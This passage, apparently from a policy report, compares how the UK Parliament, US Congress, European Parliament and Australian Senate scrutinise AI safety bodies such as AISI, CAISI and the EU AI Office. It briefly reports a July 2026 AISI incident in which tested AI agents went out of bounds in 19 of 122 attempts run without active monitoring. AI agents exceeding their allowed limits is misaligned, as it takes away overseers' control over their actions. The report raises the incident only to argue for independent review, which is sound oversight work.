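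But the government can delay the committee's reports by months. The ISC sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, in October 2019. Parliament dissolved for the December election before he cleared it, so the public voted without seeing it. He cleared it almost immediately after the election, but by then there was no committee to publish it, and the government took until July 2020 to set up a new one.

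Delays can also have more routine causes. The ISC finished its Iran report in November 2023, and the checks were still going on 16 months later, in March 2025, with an election in between. A report on AISI's testing that took that long to clear would probably cover models that companies had already replaced.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has also had trouble getting staff. It had 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million when Parliament expanded its remit in 2013. By 2024/25 it had nine posts and £1.425 million, while some of the organisations it oversees had roughly doubled in size. The committee wrote that staffing and other problems had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

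The Cabinet Office employed the ISC's staff and set their budget, even though the ISC oversees two of the department's units. In 2013 both sides agreed that this was wrong and that the staff should move out. The committee has since accused the Cabinet Office of interfering in how the committee's office is run and ignoring promises to protect its staff from pressure. AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office too, so an ISC inquiry into AISI would depend on staff whose employer also runs the institute.

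Relations have since improved. Lord Beamish, the ISC's chair, told the Lords in February 2026 that the committee's budget had risen after its first meeting with the Prime Minister in ten years, and that talks about moving its staff were continuing (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). In April the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the department had agreed to the extra staff and money and was reviewing the memorandum (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). The review is an opportunity to add AISI to the list, which would need the agreement of the Prime Minister and the committee but no new Act.

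There is a good case for adding AISI to the ISC's remit. The ISC has long complained that national security work is moving into departmental teams that it is not allowed to examine and that select committees cannot examine properly. AISI's tests for biological and cyber threats fit that description well.

### Deciding what to black out

In 2026 the House of Commons gave the ISC a different job that may suit AISI better. Ministers usually decide what to black out on security grounds, but the House gave that decision to the ISC for government documents about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. MPs demanded the documents on 4 February through a humble address, a motion that asks the monarch for papers and in practice orders the government to produce them.

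The Intelligence and Security Committee agreed a procedure with the Cabinet Office, and on 5 March it considered one document with a proposed redaction. It said it approved the redaction because publishing the information would have harmed national security or international relations (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). The government published the first batch of papers on 11 March and a second on 1 June. In November, Little (2026) told Beamish that the police had cleared more documents for release, and that officials would check whether any needed to go to his committee.

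That first ruling favoured the government, and a decision on one document is little evidence of whether the ISC would resist an unreasonable request. The procedure is still promising. The House could use it to order the production of AISI's records of a particular event, and MPs and peers with security clearance could decide what had to stay secret. The first Mandelson papers were published within five weeks of the vote, much faster than an ISC report.

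The ISC considered harm to national security and international relations, so a motion about AISI would need to add a test for commercial harm or leave companies' secrets unprotected. MPs would also have to overcome the government's usual majority, which is difficult without a scandal.

### Questioning the European Central Bank

The European Parliament scrutinises banking supervision without a committee like the ISC. Before the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it agreed with the Parliament on rules for how it would be questioned. The head of the ECB's supervisory board appears at public hearings, and the ECB should answer written questions within five weeks. The ECB can also discuss confidential matters in private with the chair and vice-chairs of the Parliament's economic committee. Nobody takes minutes, and everyone present must sign a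 promise not to reveal what they heard.

The political scientist Adina Akbik studied how well the questioning worked in the first years. She collected the questions that members of the European Parliament asked about banking supervision, in letters and at hearings, and sorted them by how demanding they were. Members sometimes asked only for information, sometimes asked the ECB to justify a decision, and occasionally asked it to change course. She also judged how fully the ECB replied and whether it agreed to change anything.

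Akbik found that the ECB generally answered committee members' questions but seldom changed what it did as a result. This was partly because secrecy stopped it from discussing individual banks, and partly because members often asked about matters that a banking supervisor did not control. The closed talks may have gone better, but no one outside the room, including Akbik, could check.

Akbik's method would be easy to apply to AISI. It would class Narayan's reply about Grok as a refusal to provide information, although Parliament's records list it as an answer. Coding every question about AISI in this way would also show how often MPs asked about the institute's own work and how often about AI policy in general.

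In 2016 the European Union's auditors reported that the European Central Bank had withheld documents they needed to judge how efficiently it supervised banks. The two bodies did not agree on terms of access until 2019. Auditors who have read the files can tell members of parliament which questions to ask, so the delay probably weakened parliament's questioning of the bank as well.

### The Facebook documents

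In November 2018 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee obtained confidential Facebook records without going through a public body. The committee was investigating disinformation and the use of personal data, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused to give evidence. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, learned that Ted Kramer, an American businessman, was visiting London. Kramer's company, Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal Facebook emails that the court had ordered it to keep secret.

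Parliament sent an official to Kramer's hotel with an order to hand over the documents. When he did not comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or prison. He gave them the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages the next month. These showed that Facebook had let some companies keep special access to data about users' friends after cutting off others. Facebook replied that the documents were misleading without context, a fair point, since they came from its opponent in a lawsuit. Kramer had to explain himself to the Californian court.

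The committee's success was partly luck. The threat of prison frightened a visitor who was alone in London, but it would probably have had less effect on a large company with good lawyers. Leading AI companies have staff in London, and Google DeepMind is based there, so a committee could try ordering one of them to hand over its safety tests. If it succeeded, MPs would learn about the company, but they would learn about AISI's work only if the papers mentioned it. The company might also become more cautious about what it shared with British public bodies, including AISI.

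### Which arrangement would suit AISI

| Arrangement | What opened the records | Main cost | Could a committee use it for AISI now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | The regulator's agreement, under pressure from MPs | Months of work, and fees | Yes, if AISI agrees and companies consent where necessary |
| Publication under privilege | A committee's order to an independent body | No right of reply, and less trust from firms | No, because only the whole House can order AISI's papers |
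| A closed committee | An Act of Parliament and a memorandum | Long delays, and the Prime Minister's control over publication | No, unless the memorandum changes |
| Questions under secrecy rules | European law and an agreement with the ECB | Members cannot use what they hear in private | Yes, by agreement, but with little effect on its own |

Independent reviewers look like the best starting point. They need no new law, and companies have much less to fear from two people reading a file than from a committee publishing it. The reviewers would still need permission to see material that AISI holds on confidential terms. But a company that let AISI test a model before release would struggle to justify withholding the results a year later from reviewers bound by the same confidentiality.

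AISI's accident in July 2026 would make a good first case. As with the FSA and RBS, a public body has written an account of its own failure, and MPs cannot check it independently. Reviewers could read the records of all 122 attempts to see whether agents went out of bounds in any besides the 19 that AISI reported. They could also ask whether anyone at AISI had warned about running the tests without active monitoring. Companies would have little reason to object, because much of this evidence would belong to AISI.

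The reviewers could then check AISI's tests of a model already on sale. That would show MPs whether AISI's methods were sound, whether it had told the company about the problems it found, and what the company had done about them.

The ISC would be more useful for the most dangerous material, such as the details of tests for biological weapons. But it would be a mistake to give it sole responsibility for scrutinising AISI. Most of what MPs need to know about the institute's budget, its staff's conflicts of interest and its promises to Parliament is not a matter of national security. If the ISC took over all scrutiny of the institute, ministers would have an excuse to discuss ordinary administrative questions only in private.

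An obvious objection to all closed scrutiny is that it convinces nobody outside the room. If two reviewers say that AISI is doing a good job but cannot show why, a sceptic has to trust the reviewers instead of AISI. The GRG affair partly supports this objection. Green had told MPs that the FCA's summary was fair, but the MPs still published the whole report, and Morgan said that people needed to know they were reading an authentic copy.

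Closed scrutiny is more convincing when the public can examine some of what it produces. Knight and Walker could describe the changes they had asked the FSA to make, which anyone could then look for in the published report. The ISC marks its redactions, and it has criticised governments too harshly to be easily dismissed as their mouthpiece. The private talks at the ECB produce nothing the public can examine, so outsiders have little reason to be reassured.

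AISI's reviewers should publish more than a verdict. They could list the records they requested but did not receive, the changes AISI made at their request, and any remaining disagreements. A committee could also choose one of the institute's critics as a reviewer. Someone who had publicly doubted AISI's tests but was satisfied after reading the files would persuade more people than a former colleague who praised the institute.

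## Oversight of AI safety bodies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere

Congress has much more power over an AI safety body than a House of Commons committee does. It can write the law that creates the body, set its budget and order officials to hand over papers. The European Parliament has fewer powers, but the EU's AI Office, which it oversees, can demand information from companies and fine them. Despite Congress's extra powers, its members got very little information about the American body in 2026, mostly because the members asking the hardest questions were not the ones who could compel an answer.

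### CAISI's place in the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with the companies.

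Congress normally passes an authorising law to create a government body and set its purpose, then funds it each year through an appropriations law. Congress has funded CAISI without passing an authorising law, so the administration could change the centre's name and purpose without a vote, much as Peter Kyle did with AISI.

American cabinet secretaries do not sit in Congress, so committees do most of the questioning. The chair comes from the majority party and usually controls both hearings and subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. The most senior member from the other party, called the ranking member, can write letters and question witnesses at hearings but cannot issue a subpoena alone.

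### The December 2023 letter about research grants

Leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about the US AI Safety Institute when the institute was six weeks old. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), members of both parties wanted details of how it would award and oversee research funding. NIST had told committee staff that it planned to pay outside organisations for research, but the members could find no public call for applications. They also complained that much AI safety work relied on speculation and had not gone through proper scientific review.

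The members' request to NIST was good scrutiny in two respects. They raised the problem while NIST could still change its plans, and the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, signed alongside the ranking Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. NIST had to take the request seriously because Lucas could have followed it with a subpoena.

The letter's effect is harder to judge. NIST does not seem to have published a reply. Ten weeks later, three of the letter's signatories, including Lofgren, asked for another $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Congress allowed up to $10 million that March. NIST may have reassured the members privately, or they may have thought that an institute with a proper budget would run a better grants process. In either case, the public did not learn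 how the institute would choose whom to fund.

### Budgets and a bill for CAISI

Two years later the centre still had about the same budget. On 14 January 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House science subcommittee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). House members also wrote to the committee that controls spending about NIST and CAISI's funding for 2027. Their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), argued that NIST's expertise in measurement made it well suited to lead the government's work on AI.

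The January hearing also showed how an American committee can act on its own recommendations. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* notes that a House task force he led with the Democrat Ted Lieu made 89 recommendations in December 2024, including one to strengthen the science of AI evaluation. Obernolte said he was preparing a bill to put CAISI into law. He could write the text himself, whereas a British committee would have had to wait for the government to reply and then find time for legislation.

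The House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress had appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, accepting that nobody yet knew the right amount. The $20 million would be a ceiling, and Congress would have to vote for the money separately each year.

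The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish CAISI in law but give it no power over companies. Testing agreements would be voluntary, and the director would have no authority to regulate. The centre could not publish information from a company without that company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more on those terms, but if one told CAISI about a dangerous weakness in its safeguards, a regulator could not act on that information.

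The director would be allowed, but not required, to publish the centre's evaluations. It is also unclear how much of an evaluation would count as the company's information. The government produces the test results, but its testers may need confidential details of the model to do so. A cautious director could use that ambiguity to justify publishing nothing.

Congress would learn more than the public. Each year the commerce secretary would have to send two committees a report on the centre's budget, goals, performance measures and staff shortages, along with new AI capabilities that might threaten national security. The report would not have to include how many models the centre had tested, how many serious flaws it had found, or which companies had refused access. Members could amend the bill to require all three without changing anything else in it.

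The confidentiality clause would not stop a committee from asking for more information. It exempts companies' information from the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's exemptions do not justify withholding information from Congress. In practice, the executive branch applies this rule only to committees acting officially, not to individual members, so the committee chair's support would still matter.

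The bill would also expire after five years, so Congress would have to review the centre at least once, and members could demand changes before renewing it. A British Act for AISI could also include an expiry date.

The bill had bipartisan support, but Congress was making little progress on AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in September that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Obernolte was working on a broader proposal that would combine a law for CAISI with limits on state AI laws. Members who support CAISI may well vote against that package to protect their states' rules.

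Control of the budget also has limits, because it is a weaker threat against a department that already spends less than Congress tells it to. At a 2025 hearing with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a lawmaker said that the administration was withholding $200 million that Congress had given his department. The lawmaker also said that the department had not provided its reorganisation plan, despite a joint request from the committee's chair, according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*.

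### Letters to the Commerce Department

In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily. News organisations reported that the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements and had been blocked from publishing assessments of models.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the ranking Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify each of these actions. Khanna (2026) also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He pointed out that the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to do this research and publish evaluations as appropriate. Holding a department to its own written policy is a good technique because the department cannot easily object to it.

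The letter had weaknesses. Khanna relied on press reports for his main accusations, and he signed it alone. He also wrote that Fall had resigned and later asked why the White House had ousted him, which gave the department an easy error to correct. He asked for a reply by 1 September.

By November the main problems he had described were unresolved. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was about an eighth of AISI's.

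Lutnick's department had a poor record of answering Democrats in general. In October Lofgren wrote that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced any documents in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She set a new deadline of 6 November. Lofgren is a political opponent of the administration, but the department could disprove her claim by producing a single reply. Her requests covered the whole department, so they are evidence of how it treats the minority party rather than evidence about CAISI in particular.

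Byrne got a public hearing with AISI's director five weeks after he complained about a missed meeting. Lofgren got no formal replies in almost two years, although Congress is the more powerful institution. Byrne chairs his committee and belongs to the governing party, while Lofgren does neither. This probably explains more of the difference than the two countries' constitutions do. A fairer American comparison would be a Republican chair who demanded CAISI's papers and threatened a subpoena.

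Even a subpoena can fail, because officials may refuse to comply. The House can then vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges and rarely prosecutes officials who are following the president's instructions. The House can also sue, but that may take years.

Some laws give the minority party its own right to information. *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee Democrats, 2026) describes how Elizabeth Warren, the committee's ranking Democrat, used one in July 2026 to demand records about the enforcement of export controls on AI chips. Those controls are also the Commerce Department's responsibility. The 2018 export control law entitles both the chair and the ranking member of a relevant committee to request such information. H.R. 9363 contains no similar right, and adding one would help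 whichever party was in opposition. A department could still delay or refuse a request, but unlike ignoring an ordinary letter, that would break a specific law.

### The move towards the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

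Critics feared that political advisers might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both outcomes are possible, and AISI's move to the centre of government seems to have raised its profile.

The informality makes scrutiny harder, whatever the motive. Kratsios and Cairncross can both testify to Congress, and Kratsios did so in January. But if Commerce employs the staff while the White House directs them, each can say the other decided to stop publishing. Senators had already begun writing to the White House directly. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Kratsios and the head of the president's new AI task force to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to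 Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

### What the Government Accountability Office could add

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It accepts requests from ranking members as well as chairs, so Lofgren could use it to get answers about CAISI without a subpoena. Its auditors have a legal right to agencies' records. They could check how the centre spends its $10 million, how it chooses models to test, and who decided to stop its reports.

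That right is weakest for offices close to the president. In 2002 a court dismissed the GAO's lawsuit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. CAISI would therefore be easier to audit while its decisions and records remain in the Commerce Department.

The GAO also reported that, as of fiscal year 2024, agencies had implemented 70% of the recommendations it made four years earlier, down from 75% the year before. It measures implementation after four years because agencies seldom act on a recommendation later than that.

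This rate is much higher than the 44% that Russell and Benton found for House of Commons committees, but the two figures measure different things. The GAO's recommendations come from auditors and mostly concern management, while select committees also ask ministers to change policy. GAO staff can look inside an agency to confirm that it has acted, whereas Russell and Benton relied largely on public evidence. The GAO also applies the same four-year limit to every recommendation.

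The Public Accounts Committee is a closer match because it also works from audits. But its 93.7% rate covered only accepted recommendations and relied on departments' own reports after at least eight years. None of these rates shows whether Congress or Parliament is better at getting what it asks for.

### Inspections and alarms

In 1984 the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why Congress seemed to neglect oversight. They described two kinds of oversight, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, members of Congress inspect some of an agency's work on their own initiative to look for problems. With fire alarms, Congress makes rules that help citizens, companies and campaigners spot problems and complain, and members step in when somebody does.

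McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, which routinely checks agencies for problems. Patrols use up time on work that turns out to be fine, and they may miss the failures voters care about. A member who responds to a complaint spends time only on a problem that someone cares about, and gets credit for fixing it. A quiet committee may therefore be doing its job, provided that people can see when an agency goes wrong and have a reason to report it.

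AI testing does not meet that condition well. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows about it and can call a member of Congress. If CAISI tests a model too leniently, the company is unlikely to complain and the public has no way of knowing, whereas a company that finds the testing too strict can quickly send lobbyists to a member's office. Congress will therefore hear more about overly strict testing than about lenient testing, even if lenient testing is more common.

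Journalists and former officials raised most of the concerns in the United States in 2026. Khanna based his questions on press reports, and the Associated Press relied on two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Journalists and former officials notice when a director disappears or a report goes unpublished. They are less likely to reveal that a test missed something, because the testers may not know it.

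In 1994, McCubbins and Arthur Lupia argued that legislators can learn from an alarm only if they have reason to believe the person raising it, for example because that person would be penalized for lying or because someone can check the claim. Anonymous sources on a secretive body have difficulty meeting this condition, even when they are telling the truth. A committee that could inspect a few of CAISI's files could more easily tell which complaints deserved attention.

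Legislators' oversight of AI safety bodies has so far been mostly of the "fire-alarm" kind, which responds to problems after they arise. The incidents of summer 2026 prompted much of the British committees' work that autumn, and dismissals and missing reports prompted Khanna's letter. The December 2023 letter was closer to "police-patrol" oversight, since members were examining NIST's plans before anything had gone wrong. The yearly report in H.R. 9363 would make a modest form of police-patrol oversight routine.

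### The European Parliament and the AI Office

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. It enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that provide these models, test the models itself, and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

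These powers change what a legislature needs to ask. MPs worry that companies may refuse to show AISI a model, whereas members of the European Parliament need to know whether the AI Office uses its powers and treats companies consistently. If the office never opened a case, the reason could be that companies were complying or that officials were reluctant to act.

Members from two of the Parliament's committees formed a working group to follow how the Commission applies the Act. Their best-documented intervention came in March 2025, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Several of the members who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a draft code of practice for companies, which independent experts were writing with the AI Office's support. The members objected that the draft made it optional for companies to assess some risks to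 fundamental rights and democracy, and called this dangerous and undemocratic.

The members got part of what they wanted. The final code, published that July, directed companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying the dangers of their models. But they were not among the four risks that it required every company with a model in the most powerful class to assess. Campaign groups had made similar complaints, so the members deserve only some of the credit for the change.

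Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can also formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers. All of these warnings go to the Commission, so if officials ignored one, members of the Parliament might never find out. Members could usefully ask for a yearly report on how many warnings the office received and what it did about each.

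Members of the European Parliament can request documents in the same way as any EU citizen, but the AI Act requires officials to protect companies' trade secrets. A dispute about Covid-19 vaccines suggests what might happen after a refusal. In 2021 the Commission gave several members heavily redacted copies of its contracts with vaccine makers, and the members sued. In July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not properly justified some of the redactions, including its removal of names from declarations that its negotiators had no conflicts of interest. The Commission appealed.

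The court did not accept privacy as a sufficient reason to withhold the declarations, which is encouraging for members who want to see similar ones from the AI Office's staff and advisers. But the members in that case waited about three years for the ruling.

The EU's outside watchdogs have so far done little that bears directly on the AI Office. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission for weak coordination and monitoring of AI investment, but its audit covered spending from before the office opened. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in November 2025 that the Commission had rushed several legislative proposals, none of them about AI, without proper consultation. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files, though, so a complaint about the AI Office could let an independent official see records that members of the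 European Parliament cannot.

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be assessing itself, and its report will probably concentrate on what the office needs. Members of the Parliament could ask the Court of Auditors to examine the office's performance at the same time. Their strongest formal sanction, a vote to dismiss the entire Commission, is far too drastic for a dispute about model testing. They will depend mainly on getting good answers to their questions, as they do when overseeing the European Central Bank's supervision of banks.

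### Australia's Senate

Legislative scrutiny in Australia has mostly concerned AI policy, because the country's AI safety institute is so new. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy. A year later the government declined this request, the committee's largest, and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. It also announced an AI safety institute inside its industry department, with A$29.9 million in funding and an advisory role but no powers to regulate.

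The Senate has two tools that would suit oversight of the new institute. Senators question officials about their departments' spending at regular hearings, usually three times a year, which is a nearly pure example of police-patrol oversight. The Senate can also order ministers to produce documents, and the government lacks the Senate majority it would need to block such an order.

Ministers often resist these orders, but the Senate has found a way to penalise refusal. In October 2025 the government would not release a review of how it appointed people to public boards, so senators voted to lengthen question time, when ministers must answer questions in the chamber, until they received it. The government published the review in December. Nobody had to go to court, and the penalty fell on the ministers responsible for the refusal.

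| Body | Legal basis | Access to companies | Legislature's strongest tool | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | No Act of its own; House Science Committee bill pending | Voluntary agreements | The annual budget, and subpoenas if the majority agrees | Funding followed the 2023 letter, but ABC News found in November 2026 that publication had stopped |
| AI Office (European Union) | Part of the Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Legal powers to demand information and test models | A vote to dismiss the whole Commission | A code of practice that met members' objections in part |
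| AI safety institute (Australia) | No Act of its own; part of a department | Voluntary | Senate orders to produce documents | None yet for the institute; ministers declined the Senate committee's call for a dedicated AI law |
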